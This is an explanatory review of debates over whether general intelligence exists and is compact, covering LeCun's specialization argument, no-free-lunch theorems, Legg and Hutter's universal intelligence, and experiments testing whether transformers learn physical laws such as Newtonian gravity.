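Shared principles would be less useful if no single way of thinking worked well across fields. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls general intelligence *compact* if a single method, not itself made up of narrow ones, can solve most real-world problems efficiently. Getting better at prediction in one field should then reliably help in others. The alternative is that general intelligence is an *ensemble*, meaning that efficient general problem-solving always requires combining many narrow methods, in which case each field has to be learned more or less separately.

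The post's author leans towards the ensemble, mostly because of how human brains recognise things. Damage to one region can leave a person unable to tell faces apart but still able to recognise objects, and a much rarer condition does the reverse. At six months, babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. But in people born blind, the brain area that normally handles vision can take on reading braille, which suggests a more flexible way of learning. The author admits to being unsure, with good reason, because most of this evidence concerns perception, which evolution has had far longer to specialise than abstract reasoning.

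A commenter suggested a third possibility, that the mind uses specialised methods but has a general process for creating new ones. The author replied that this was mostly what the ensemble hypothesis had meant. This possibility also leads to a different prediction, that improving the general process would help a system learn its next field faster but would not make it more accurate in the fields it already knew.

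A process that trained excellent specialists from very little data would score well on Chollet's measure even if the specialists had no ideas in common, but Krakauer and colleagues would still want to see one specialist's ideas used in another field. In practice, learning from little data may be hard to separate from reusing ideas across fields, since reusing what it already knows is one of the main ways a learner can manage with little data.

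### Tests of reuse

Even Kilov, who rejects this standard, credits it with suggesting concrete tests. Researchers can check how many examples a system needs, how much information it takes to teach the system something, and whether it can reuse what it knows after a small change to the task.

Krakauer and colleagues illustrate how much time teaching takes with research in which monkeys and people learned to pair arbitrary symbols, where the correct pairs depended on a hidden context. Both species could learn this by trial and error, and activity in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, came to reflect the context. In people, a spoken explanation could produce the same pattern within minutes. Krakauer and colleagues write that nobody has yet shown this in a language model. Language models can follow a new rule stated in a prompt, so the open question is whether the instruction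 reorganises their internal representations in a similar way.

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested whether models could reuse the rules behind Chollet's ARC puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids and asks the solver to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The models also had to write the rule as a program, judge whether other pairs followed it, invent a new example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. Five leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, solved between 63 and 89 per cent of 400 public puzzles in the usual form, but passed all five extra tests on only 21 to 58 per cent. On 50 newly written puzzles, they passed all five on 1 to 8 per cent.

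Some of that drop is arithmetic, since a model with a 90 per cent chance of passing each test independently would pass all five only 59 per cent of the time. But the models also often contradicted a rule they had written down correctly, which is a more serious problem. The study's main gap is that it didn't measure how many people would pass all five tests. Most of the models also ran on low reasoning settings, and developers have since released stronger ones.

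Melanie Mitchell, a co-author of both this study and the emergence paper, describes the wider pattern in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026). Mitchell writes that a person's ability at one task is usually some guide to their ability at similar tasks, but that this is not true of AI. In one word problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The size of the kiwis doesn't affect the answer, which is 190, yet every model that researchers at Apple tested did substantially worse when problems included irrelevant details like this. Those models are now old, so the result is better evidence that such details can cause errors than of how often they do today.

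Mitchell also objects to treating a job as a list of tasks, because most jobs require people to understand how the tasks relate and to adapt when circumstances change. A collection of specialist systems likewise has difficulty with problems that no single module covers.

### How much human thought would qualify

People would often fail such tests too, as most of Gick and Holyoak's students did until they got a hint. Kilov's objection that this standard excludes most human thinking is strongest if the standard has a strict pass mark. Chollet's measure has none, so a person who learns a new card game in ten minutes gets credit for it without discovering anything profound. Krakauer and colleagues can also reply that intelligence is a capacity, which people need not use every time they think. They can add that, on their account of culture, people pass on compact ideas through words and symbols,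 so a person can do more with less without having discovered the ideas.

A language model that learned its principles from human writing should get credit for using them well, as a student does, and if occasional reuse counts for a person, it should count for a model. In 2026, for example, an AI model solved the unit distance problem, the mathematician Paul Erdős's long-standing question about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. It did so by combining two parts of mathematics in a way that people had not really tried. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell calls this kind of unexpected combination creative.

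Mitchell also wonders how many failed approaches the model tried first, and recalls a program from decades ago that combined hundreds of mathematical ideas and left people to pick out the few good results. A long search would count against the model's efficiency. But human mathematicians also try many ideas that fail, and the proof connects two fields regardless of how long it took to find. The proof is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models show capability at best.

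The result's implications for transfer are less clear, because the model had probably already been trained on both areas. Mitchell says it is hard to know what transfer means for a system "trained on everything", especially in mathematics, where so much of what people know is written down. Chollet's measure has the same problem, since nobody outside the company that built a model can say how much relevant experience it had.

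## The view that no intelligence is general

Kilov would call a large enough collection of specialists generally intelligent, and Krakauer and colleagues would not, but both assume that general intelligence is possible. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks the idea is a mistake. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued on a podcast in December 2025 that people use "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence only seems general to humans. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

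Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors made the case at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that evolution specialised people for the tasks their survival depended on, and that limited resources favour specialists among machines too. They want AI researchers to give up generality as a goal and build systems that learn useful tasks quickly.

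### Human limits

Goldfeder and colleagues say that Magnus Carlsen, whom most people consider extremely good at chess, is good only by human standards. Computers beat him easily, and it is no longer difficult to write a program that can. Since Carlsen is about the best that human adaptation has managed, they conclude that humans in general are bad at chess. LeCun's explanation is that brains lack the speed and memory to search enough possible continuations.

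Proponents of this view think people miss the limits of human intelligence because they compare themselves with other people. Walking across a cluttered room feels easy and chess feels hard, but computers mastered chess long before robots could walk well. On this account, walking feels easy because evolution made us so good at it. Other animals also do some things far better than people, such as finding their way by echoes.

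The chess example shows that human play is far from the best possible, but generality is about the range of tasks a system can do. A chess engine can beat Carlsen but do nothing else, so his loss is what one would expect when a generalist plays a specialist. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) uses a chess champion to make nearly the opposite point. If someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. Hassabis similarly told LeCun that it is amazing that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

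LeCun and his co-authors have a stronger argument when they say that people can learn only a tiny fraction of all possible tasks. There are about a million ways to fill in a form with 20 yes-or-no questions, and the number of possible rules for which completed forms to accept has more than 315,000 digits. Nearly all of those rules follow no pattern, so learning one means memorising about a million separate answers.

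But people lose almost nothing by failing to learn rules like these. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, consider unstructured problems no more interesting than predicting coin flips. A better measure of how narrow people are would be the share of useful, structured tasks that they can't learn, and nobody knows how large that share is.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

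LeCun also has a mathematical argument. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, he says a completely general intelligence can never exist, for the same reason that the "no free lunch" theorems limit what any learning system can learn efficiently. David Wolpert and others proved these theorems in the 1990s, and a very small case shows how they work.

Suppose three mushrooms, A, B and C, are each either poisonous or safe, which makes eight possible combinations. A learner finds out about A and B and has to guess C. If A and B are both poisonous, two combinations remain, one with C poisonous and one with C safe. If all eight combinations were equally likely at the start, these two are still equally likely, so A and B provide no information about C.

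The same is true whatever A and B turn out to be. A learner who always assumes that C is like A will be right in four of the eight combinations, and one who always assumes the opposite will be right in the other four. The most sophisticated neural network would also be right half the time. Lattimore and Hutter prove more generally that if every way of labelling the inputs is equally likely and there are *k* possible labels, any method will on average get (*k* − 1)/*k* of the unseen cases wrong, which is half of them with two labels and nine-tenths with ten.

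The theorem is correct, but it assumes that all combinations are equally likely, which amounts to assuming that the past is no guide to the future. Lattimore and Hutter point out that on this assumption, after a thousand years of blue skies, tomorrow's sky is as likely to be green as blue. In real problems, some combinations are more likely than others. Mushrooms that grow together are often the same species, so suppose that "all poisonous" and "all safe" each have a probability of 1/4, and the other six combinations 1/12 each. If A and B are poisonous, the chance that C is too becomes (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12), or 75 per cent.

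The theorem does not favour specialists either. If all combinations were equally likely, a mushroom specialist would do no better than anyone else. Specialists do well because their fields have patterns that suit their methods. How many fields one learner can do well in therefore depends on how much those fields have in common.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real-world problems have a lot in common, because real data tend to be simple. They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data. A very short program can print a million ones, but the results of a million coin tosses usually need a program about a million bits long. Fewer than one in 500,000 random strings can be shortened by 20 bits or more, whereas real datasets usually compress a great deal.

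To test whether a learner built for one field suits others, the researchers took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, rearranged them as images, and used them to train networks designed for photographs. The tables had no spatial structure for these networks to use, but the networks still found solutions simple enough for the researchers to prove limits on their error rates for new cases. This is good evidence that one learning method can work in many fields, as AlphaZero's did for three games. It doesn't show that a single trained network could handle all those fields at once, or that a network designed for photographs would do as well on tables as one designed for tables.

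A preference for simple rules can also mislead a learner whose examples are unrepresentative. Lattimore and Hutter imagine 16 strings of four binary digits, each labelled with its own first digit. A learner that has seen only the eight strings starting with 0 will probably settle on the simplest rule, that every label is 0, and get the other eight wrong.

### Proteins and laundry

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue from limited resources. A system that spends all its energy on a few tasks should beat one that spreads it over many, and if the number of tasks is infinite, each gets almost none. This argument is separate from the no-free-lunch theorem, which would hold even if energy were unlimited, though they present it as a restatement of the theorem. They find the same pattern in nature, where an organism suited to many environments is rarely the best adapted to any one of them, and in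 markets, where competition eliminates firms that do a job less well than their rivals.

Their slogan is that the AI that folds our proteins should not also fold our laundry. They argue that AlphaFold did so well because its designers concentrated on proteins. A system that had to learn both jobs would probably be worse at each than a specialist, partly because learning one can interfere with the other (negative transfer).

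This comparison gives the general system the same amount of computing as a single specialist, although it has to do the work of many. Suppose 100 specialists each need 100 units of computing, or 10,000 in total. If half of what each one learns is common to all of them, a single system could learn that half once, using 50 units, and then use 50 more for each task. It would match the specialists with 5,050 units and could use the remaining 4,950 to improve. If the tasks have nothing in common, the single system saves nothing, and if they interfere with one another, it does worse. Experiments are needed to find out which of these is true of proteins and laundry.

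Goldfeder and colleagues also allow an important exception to the claim, which is that a combined system could match the specialists if it contained specialised parts. Mixture-of-experts models work this way, sending each input to only some of their parameters. Goldfeder and colleagues also recommend combining specialists into larger systems where necessary. Hassabis's plan for a general model that calls on AlphaFold seems to meet this condition. LeCun himself told Manyika that he hopes for more generic scientific models, trained on data from many sources and then adapted to particular experiments, which is close to what Ho wants to build.

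### Universal intelligence

The "universal intelligence" that Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing with general intelligence has a formal definition. Legg and Hutter start from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

Here π is the agent, which can be a program or a person. An environment μ is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game that rewards winning. E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity in bits, and Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

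The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit of complexity. Legg and Hutter base this weighting on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. A more complicated formula also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 but continues with 58, which would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test. Legg and Hutter want their measure to reward agents that likewise prefer the simpler explanation.

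The weights heavily penalise specialists. If one environment takes 10 bits to describe and another takes 30, an agent that gets the full reward in the second and nothing anywhere else scores 2^(−30), or about one in a billion. An agent that gets only 1 per cent of the reward in the first scores about 10,000 times as much. This is why Deep Blue has a very low universal intelligence, lower than that of a crude program that records which actions have brought rewards before. Legg and Hutter suspect that people may not score very highly either, because much of the brain is specialised for processing information from the senses.

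*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor to justify the weights. This matters because different weights could change how the same agents rank.

Goldfeder and colleagues reject the definition as unachievable, because no finite system could do well in every environment that a computer can simulate. But Υ sets no minimum score, and an agent can fail in nearly all of the more complex environments with little effect on its total. Only the maximum score is unachievable. It belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run. Their complaint that the measure is hard to use in practice is fairer. Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) tried to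 build a practical test from it in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

### The Turing-machine argument

Hassabis argued that a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the kind of problem it learns from, and he didn't claim that people are universally intelligent. A *Turing machine* is a mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any calculation a computer program can. Hassabis considers human brains and AI foundation models to be approximate Turing machines, and therefore general.

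Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that brains are even approximately Turing machines. They say that even if they were, people could deal with only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, because their time, memory and attention are limited.

Neither argument settles much. A laptop is also an approximate Turing machine, and few people would call it generally intelligent. Being able to run any program is different from being able to find the right one. Someone with enough paper and a very long life could do AlphaFold's calculations by hand, but might never have worked out which calculations to do. Hassabis needs evidence about learning, which the theory of Turing machines doesn't provide because it is about computation.

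The reply about finite resources has the opposite fault of ruling out too much. Every physical system is finite, so nothing could ever count as general, and we could no longer use the word to distinguish Carlsen from a chess engine. In ordinary use, "general" is a matter of degree. A general practitioner can't treat every disease and is worse than a cardiologist at treating hearts, but the title is still useful to patients. Chollet uses the word in this way when he calls human intelligence general only in a limited sense. Goldfeder and colleagues call that a contradiction in terms, but it isn't one if generality is a matter of degree.

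### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, or SAI, as a replacement for AGI. An SAI could learn to outperform people at anything people can do, and learn useful tasks that people can't do. It would not have to be good at any of these tasks beforehand. They would measure progress by how fast a system acquires new skills.

This is close to Chollet's definition, as they acknowledge, but they object to his use of human intelligence as the benchmark. A system that learns by playing against itself, for example, can become better than any person without imitating one, so human performance may be the wrong target.

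They say a good definition must be achievable, consistent and measurable, but it isn't clear that SAI is more measurable than the alternatives. They criticise OpenAI's definition of AGI, outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, because testing it would take an ever-growing list of tasks. But SAI requires that a system can learn to beat people at anything they do, and testing that would take an even longer list. They also leave "useful" undefined.

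"Speed" needs a definition too. One robot might learn to sort recycling in an hour by practising 10 million times in a simulator, while another takes a week but needs only 50 real attempts. The first learns in less time, but the second would be much more useful for a job that nobody can simulate. Chollet's measure at least explicitly gives learners a lower score for needing more experience.

### How much of the dispute is about words

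Much of the disagreement over whether any intelligence is general is about terminology, and LeCun comes close to saying so. He tells Manyika that there is "a question of vocabulary" and that he objects to the word "general". He also says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. In a LessWrong discussion, *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, one participant described a similar position as "a purely terminological complaint".

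The two sides also want much the same thing. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that humans have (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). An SAI would meet that definition once it had time to learn, and it would also have to surpass people at physical work. Both men also care about learning new tasks. Hassabis listed learning from a few examples and learning continuously among the abilities AI still lacked. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, LeCun judges intelligence by how a system solves new problems without prior training, not by its accumulated knowledge.

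Goldfeder and colleagues reply that words matter when they define the goal of a field. If researchers believe that humans are general, they may try to copy a human and neglect useful things that no human can do. This warning is reasonable, but it is advice about what to build, and someone who thinks humans are general could follow it too.

### Predictions that still divide them

The clearest disagreement is about whether large language models can lead to human-level intelligence. LeCun said at Davos that training on text alone will never produce it, and he was still calling these models a dead end in July 2026, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. Hassabis also thought in January that AI systems were "nowhere near" AGI as he defines it, but that one or two more breakthroughs might be enough. He put the chance of reaching it within the decade at 50 per cent.

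One of LeCun's reasons is that language models produce text one token at a time, so errors should accumulate. If each token has an independent probability *e* of being wrong, the chance that all *n* tokens are right is (1 − *e*)^*n*. At an error rate of 1 per cent, that chance is 37 per cent for 100 tokens and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 tokens. But the formula applies only if a model cannot notice and correct its mistakes. One serious uncorrected error invalidates a mathematical proof, yet an AI model solved the unit distance problem. LeCun accepts that some systems now generate many candidate answers and pick the best, but he calls this a very primitive form of search.

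His other reason concerns the physical world. A language model can give a probability to every possible next word because the number of words is limited, but nobody can do the same for every possible next frame of a video. LeCun's alternative, JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture), learns a simplified representation of a scene and makes predictions within it, ignoring unpredictable details, much as a physicist predicts the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. He wants such a system to predict the result of each possible action so that it can plan. He calls this a world model, and his company, AMI Labs, is trying to build one from video.

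LeCun and his co-authors therefore expect systems with world models of this kind to adapt faster than models that predict tokens. Researchers could test this by training both kinds of system with the same amount of computing, then giving them an unfamiliar physical job, such as folding a type of garment neither had seen. They would count how many attempts each system needed.

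## Whether a predictor learns the law behind its data

LeCun wants networks that can predict the result of an action, and Ho wants one that can find Newton's laws in raw measurements. Both goals require a network to learn what produces its data as well as how the data usually continue. Planetary orbits are a good test of whether networks do this, because physicists know the law and a computer can simulate as many orbits as a network needs.

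### When the sun's mass doubles

Suppose a planet circles its sun at a distance of 1 and a speed of 1, in units where GM, the gravitational constant times the sun's mass, is also 1. The sun's mass then suddenly doubles. For a moment the planet has the same position and speed as before, but its energy per unit of mass is now

v²/2 − GM/r = 1/2 − 2 = −3/2.

Under Newton's law, the new orbit is an ellipse. Its *semi-major axis*, half its longest diameter, is GM divided by twice the size of that energy, or 2/3. The planet was moving at right angles to the line from the sun, so the distance of 1 becomes its farthest point. The longest diameter is 4/3, so its closest approach is 1/3. The planet's year shrinks from 6.28 to 3.42 units of time.

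A system that only continues curves keeps predicting a circular orbit after the mass changes. After half of the new orbital period, it places the planet 69 degrees further round, still at a distance of 1. The planet has actually moved to the opposite side of the sun, at a third of that distance. Before the change, continuing the curve and applying the law gave the same answers, so accuracy on ordinary orbits can't show which method a network uses.

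### A network that predicts orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each had one star and up to ten planets, and the network learned to predict the next positions from the earlier ones. Its training data contained no masses or forces.

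On new solar systems, the network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999. R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, so 1 is perfect. For predictions one step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that from assuming each planet stays where it is.

Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits well, using ellipses. As MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) explains, Newton's law went further because it also covered cannonballs and the tides. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether their network had learned a more general law like Newton's or could only predict orbits, as Kepler did.

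### The inductive bias probe

Their test, the *inductive bias probe*, examines how a network generalises when it learns a new task from very little data. The rules it tends to learn reveal its inductive bias. A network that has learned Newtonian mechanics should tend to learn rules that depend on masses, positions and velocities.

The steps are easier to follow in a simpler puzzle, which Vafa compares to a frog on a row of lily pads. The frog calls out "left", "right" or "stay" as it moves, and a network trained only on these calls learns to predict which ones can come next. The frog starts on the first pad, so "right, right, left" and "stay, right, stay" both leave it on the second. The frog's current pad is the *state*, meaning everything about the past that affects what can happen next.

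The experimenters give each pad a random label, 0 or 1. They build a dataset of 100 examples, each pairing a sequence of calls with the label of the pad where the frog ends up. They *fine-tune* a copy of the network on these examples, or train it a little further on the new task, and then use the copy to label other sequences. They do this 100 times, each with new labels and a fresh copy, and compare the predictions for pairs of sequences.

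*Respecting state* measures how often two sequences that end on the same pad get the same label. *Distinguishing state* measures how often sequences that end on different pads get different labels. Vafa and colleagues rescale both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both measures are necessary because a network that labelled every sequence 0 would always give the same label to sequences that end on the same pad, but would never distinguish one pad from another.

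The networks did well with two or three pads but worse with more. With five pads, the transformer scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it, even though its top prediction for the next call was always legal. An LSTM, an older type of network that updates a running summary after each call, scored 0.78 and 0.92. A running summary suits a puzzle in which only the current pad matters, so a network's design affects what it learns from the same data.

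### Five laws of gravity

For orbits, the state is a set of numbers, so Vafa and colleagues replaced the random labels with simple functions of the masses, relative positions and velocities. They compared the transformer with an *oracle*, a simple model given the true state. The transformer's predictions were often similar for orbits in very different states and different for orbits in nearly the same state.

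They also fine-tuned the transformer to predict gravitational force directly. Its predictions for our own solar system were poor, although it had seen the correct force at 1 per cent of the points. In a larger test on 10,000 simulated systems, they used *symbolic regression*, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law that the predictions implied. Five samples produced five different laws. One of them was

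F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)),

where m₁ is the planet's mass. Three of the five formulas left out distance altogether. When the search used the oracle's predictions instead, it found Newton's law all five times.

The cosines probably don't describe anything inside the network. The search could use only addition, multiplication, sines, cosines, exponentials and reciprocals, so inaccurate predictions were likely to produce odd formulas. More importantly, the formula changed from sample to sample, so the network did not seem to be applying any single law, right or wrong.

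The comparison with the oracle is somewhat unfair because the oracle received each planet's mass, which the transformer couldn't infer from the planet's positions. The force on a planet depends on its mass, but a light planet and a heavy one follow almost the same path around a much heavier star. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two correct forces from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, whose motion does reveal both masses. The law it implied was F ∝ m₁/e^r, which weakens with distance but is still wrong, so the missing masses probably don't explain the whole failure.

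### Enough of the board to play Othello

In Othello, two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and turn over each other's discs. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on lists of moves from 20 million games, without showing them a board. The transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9 per cent of the time. But it scored lower on both of the probe's measures than a transformer with no Othello training, with 0.70 against 0.71 for respecting state and 0.62 against 0.84 for distinguishing it.

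Different boards can allow the same legal moves, and the networks only had to learn which moves could come next. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often put discs in the wrong places but still produced a board with the right legal moves. On the probe, networks were also more likely to treat two boards alike if both allowed the same moves. Grouping boards this way is a kind of coarse-graining, which Krakauer and colleagues consider central to intelligence, but the networks kept only the details that mattered for the training task.

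Other tests in the same paper favour the trained transformer. After further training to say which colour had more discs, it was right 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the transformer with no Othello training. It also did better on two other questions about the board. It had learned something useful from Othello that the probe did not detect, perhaps because the probe used only reorderings of a single ten-move opening. Across all the networks, higher probe scores tended to go with better results on these questions, but the transformer was a clear exception.

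### Kepler's method and Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the orbit failure to how the transformer received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, like a word. At the start of training, the network has no information that bin 3,000 is closer to bin 3,001 than to bin 6,000, so it has to learn the order of the bins from examples.

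The trained network had learned this order only roughly. When Liu and colleagues looked for a direction in its token representations that matched position, the best one had an R² of 0.86, and points on a circle came out as four fuzzy clouds. They argue that a network without a good map can't calculate distances reliably, let alone forces. But the network predicted positions extremely well, so it may have stored a better map in a form that this test misses, as they acknowledge.

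In smaller experiments on a simple back-and-forth motion, the quality of the map depended on the number of bins V and the number of training tokens D:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15.

With ten times as many bins, a network would need about 14 times as much data to learn an equally good map.

Liu and colleagues made three changes, each adding an inductive bias. For *spatial smoothness*, they gave the network coordinates as ordinary numbers, so that nearby positions had similar inputs. But this let small errors feed into later predictions and grow until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. For *spatial stability*, they added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to recover from its own errors. With both changes, the network predicted orbits better than the best version with bins, whatever the amount of training data.

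This network still seemed to predict orbits more from the shape of the ellipse, as Kepler did, than from the force, as Newton did. It used up to 100 past positions. Liu and colleagues could read the size and shape of the ellipse from its internal numbers with an R² of 0.998, but the force with an R² of only about 0.9. They then imposed *temporal locality*, letting the network use only the two latest positions. R² rose to 0.999 for the force and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse.

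Two positions are enough because of the form of Newton's law. If Δt is the short time between observations, then

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. A network given 100 positions can find the bend by fitting an ellipse, but one given only two has to calculate it from the planet's distance and direction from the sun.

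The same equation makes the high force score less impressive. Anyone who knows the previous, current and next positions can calculate the acceleration, and so the force. A network that accurately predicts the next position from the last two therefore has almost everything needed to calculate the force. The score shows that the network handles these orbits correctly, but not that it has learned a law it could apply under different conditions.

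### How much the fixes assume

According to the conference abstract of *From Kepler to Newton*, the biases "do not need to know that much about the underlying law". That is fair for smoothness and stability, since many physical quantities vary smoothly and most measurements contain noise. It is much less convincing for temporal locality, because Liu and colleagues chose two positions knowing that, in Newtonian mechanics, a planet's current position and velocity determine where it goes next.

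The Keplerian network, which used 100 positions, predicted orbits better because the extra points made it less sensitive to noise. A researcher who didn't know Newton's law and selected a network by accuracy alone would have chosen the Keplerian one.

Two positions were also enough only because GM was 1 in every orbit that Liu and colleagues used. Two positions give a planet's distance and velocity but not the mass of its sun. A third position is needed to estimate the acceleration, which gives GM when multiplied by the distance squared. If the sun's mass doubled, the two-position network would keep using the old mass and draw the same circle as a system that had learned nothing about gravity. Vafa and colleagues' simulated stars ranged from half the sun's mass to five times it, so two positions would not have been enough there.

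Researchers have had more success when they build in more of the physics. Vafa and colleagues point to earlier work in which Pablo Lemos, Shirley Ho and others recovered the law of gravity from a network trained on orbits. Lemos and his colleagues built Newton's laws of motion into the network's design, but they still had to find the force law and the masses of the bodies.

Experiments with *cellular automata*, grids of cells that all change according to a local rule, suggest that other fields need different assumptions. In *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (2026), a standard image-processing network had access to the whole grid at eight successive moments but completed only 18.9 per cent of new sequences. The paper's remedy is also called temporal locality, but it means storing each observed situation with what happened next, rather than shortening the network's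 memory.

### Reading the force without retraining

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that Vafa and colleagues got their result because the transformer had learned some physics and fine-tuning erased it. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged, and estimated the force with a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers. On 50 sets of orbits outside the training range, the estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. The correlation was 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw positions and 0.05 for a fully fine-tuned network. Fine-tuning had weakened the network's representations of speed and distance but not of mass.

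Internò and colleagues blame fine-tuning data in which the star's mass was always 1. This criticism applies to Vafa and colleagues' test on our solar system, but not to the test that produced five different laws, which used about 9,000 systems with varied stars. The linear probe was also off by about 25 per cent on average, so it recovered the physics only approximately.

Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. In a simulation of an exploding star, Internò and colleagues' networks predicted poorly, and a linear probe for energy had an error of 140 per cent. Full fine-tuning cut the error to 18 per cent, but only because the extra training had taught the network the new task.

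Linear probes have the opposite weakness, since they can find information that a network doesn't use. Internò and colleagues derive an upper limit on a linear probe's error that tightens as the network's predictions improve. By that reasoning, a linear probe should be able to recover the force at least partly from any network that predicts orbits well, including one that fits ellipses, such as Liu and colleagues' 100-position network. The two orbit results are therefore compatible. The transformer probably contained rough information about forces but did not rely on it when it learned a new task from a few examples.

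A readable state doesn't guarantee correct rules of motion either. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) showed this in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, using a simulated cart that has to swing up a pole and balance it. They gave a planning program the exact state but added errors to its rule for predicting the next state. Probes could still read the state perfectly, but the program controlled the cart worse as the errors grew.

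Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also tested trained agents on this task and two other simple ones. Some agents that worked from images performed well even though their internal predictions were almost worthless. In one type of agent, they removed the parts that had learned directly which actions earn rewards, so that it had to plan with its internal predictions alone. Its performance dropped sharply on two of the tasks. LeCun wants systems to plan with this kind of prediction, so a good score on a task is not enough to show that a system has the world model he wants.

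### Changing the conditions

A more direct test changes something that the law covers but the training data did not. *Reference frames are the static limit of a dynamical representation* (2026) reports the experiment closest to the doubled sun, in which models predicted where thrown objects with hidden masses would land. When the masses were outside the training range, a network's error stayed at about 5 cm even after eight observed throws. A model with the law of motion built in reduced its error to 1.1 cm.

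With familiar kinds of objects, the network learned faster than the law-based model, needing 1.5 throws instead of 2.5 to reach an error of 3 cm. Like Liu and colleagues' Keplerian network, it did better as long as conditions stayed close to those in training.

*Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models from Imposed Structure* (2026) reports a similar contrast for a simulated fluid. A model with some built-in physical structure, trained at a gravity of 1.0, was just as accurate at 1.5. A model without that structure fitted the training data well, with an error of 0.00003, but its error rose to 1.06 at the new gravity.

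There is also a mathematical reason to test networks this way. *Semigroup-JEPA* (2026), which builds on LeCun's JEPA design, points out that low error at the gravity values used in training puts no limit on the error at a new value. A limit requires an assumption about how gravity affects the motion. For an object in free flight, the simple assumption is that doubling gravity doubles its effect on the velocity. Someone has to supply that assumption, though, and the designers of these experiments already knew the physics.

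### When nobody knows the law

Vafa hopes that tests on problems with known answers will show which systems to trust when "we don't really know what the truth is", as he told MIT. The orbit experiments show how difficult this could be. Liu and colleagues' most accurate network did not represent the force best, and they had to know about forces already to recognise this. Vafa and colleagues' probe also requires someone to propose a world model first. The two methods can help researchers check an existing theory but cannot supply a new one.

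A researcher could test a predictor without knowing the full law of motion by checking quantities that should stay constant, such as energy. *Prediction Is Not Physics* (2026) compares ways to learn such quantities from observations. It also reports that a network's simulated motion can look fairly accurate while its energy fluctuates 7,500 to 36,000 times more than in the true motion. These ratios may make the errors sound larger than they are, because the true energy hardly fluctuates, but the check could still expose a fault that position errors don't show.

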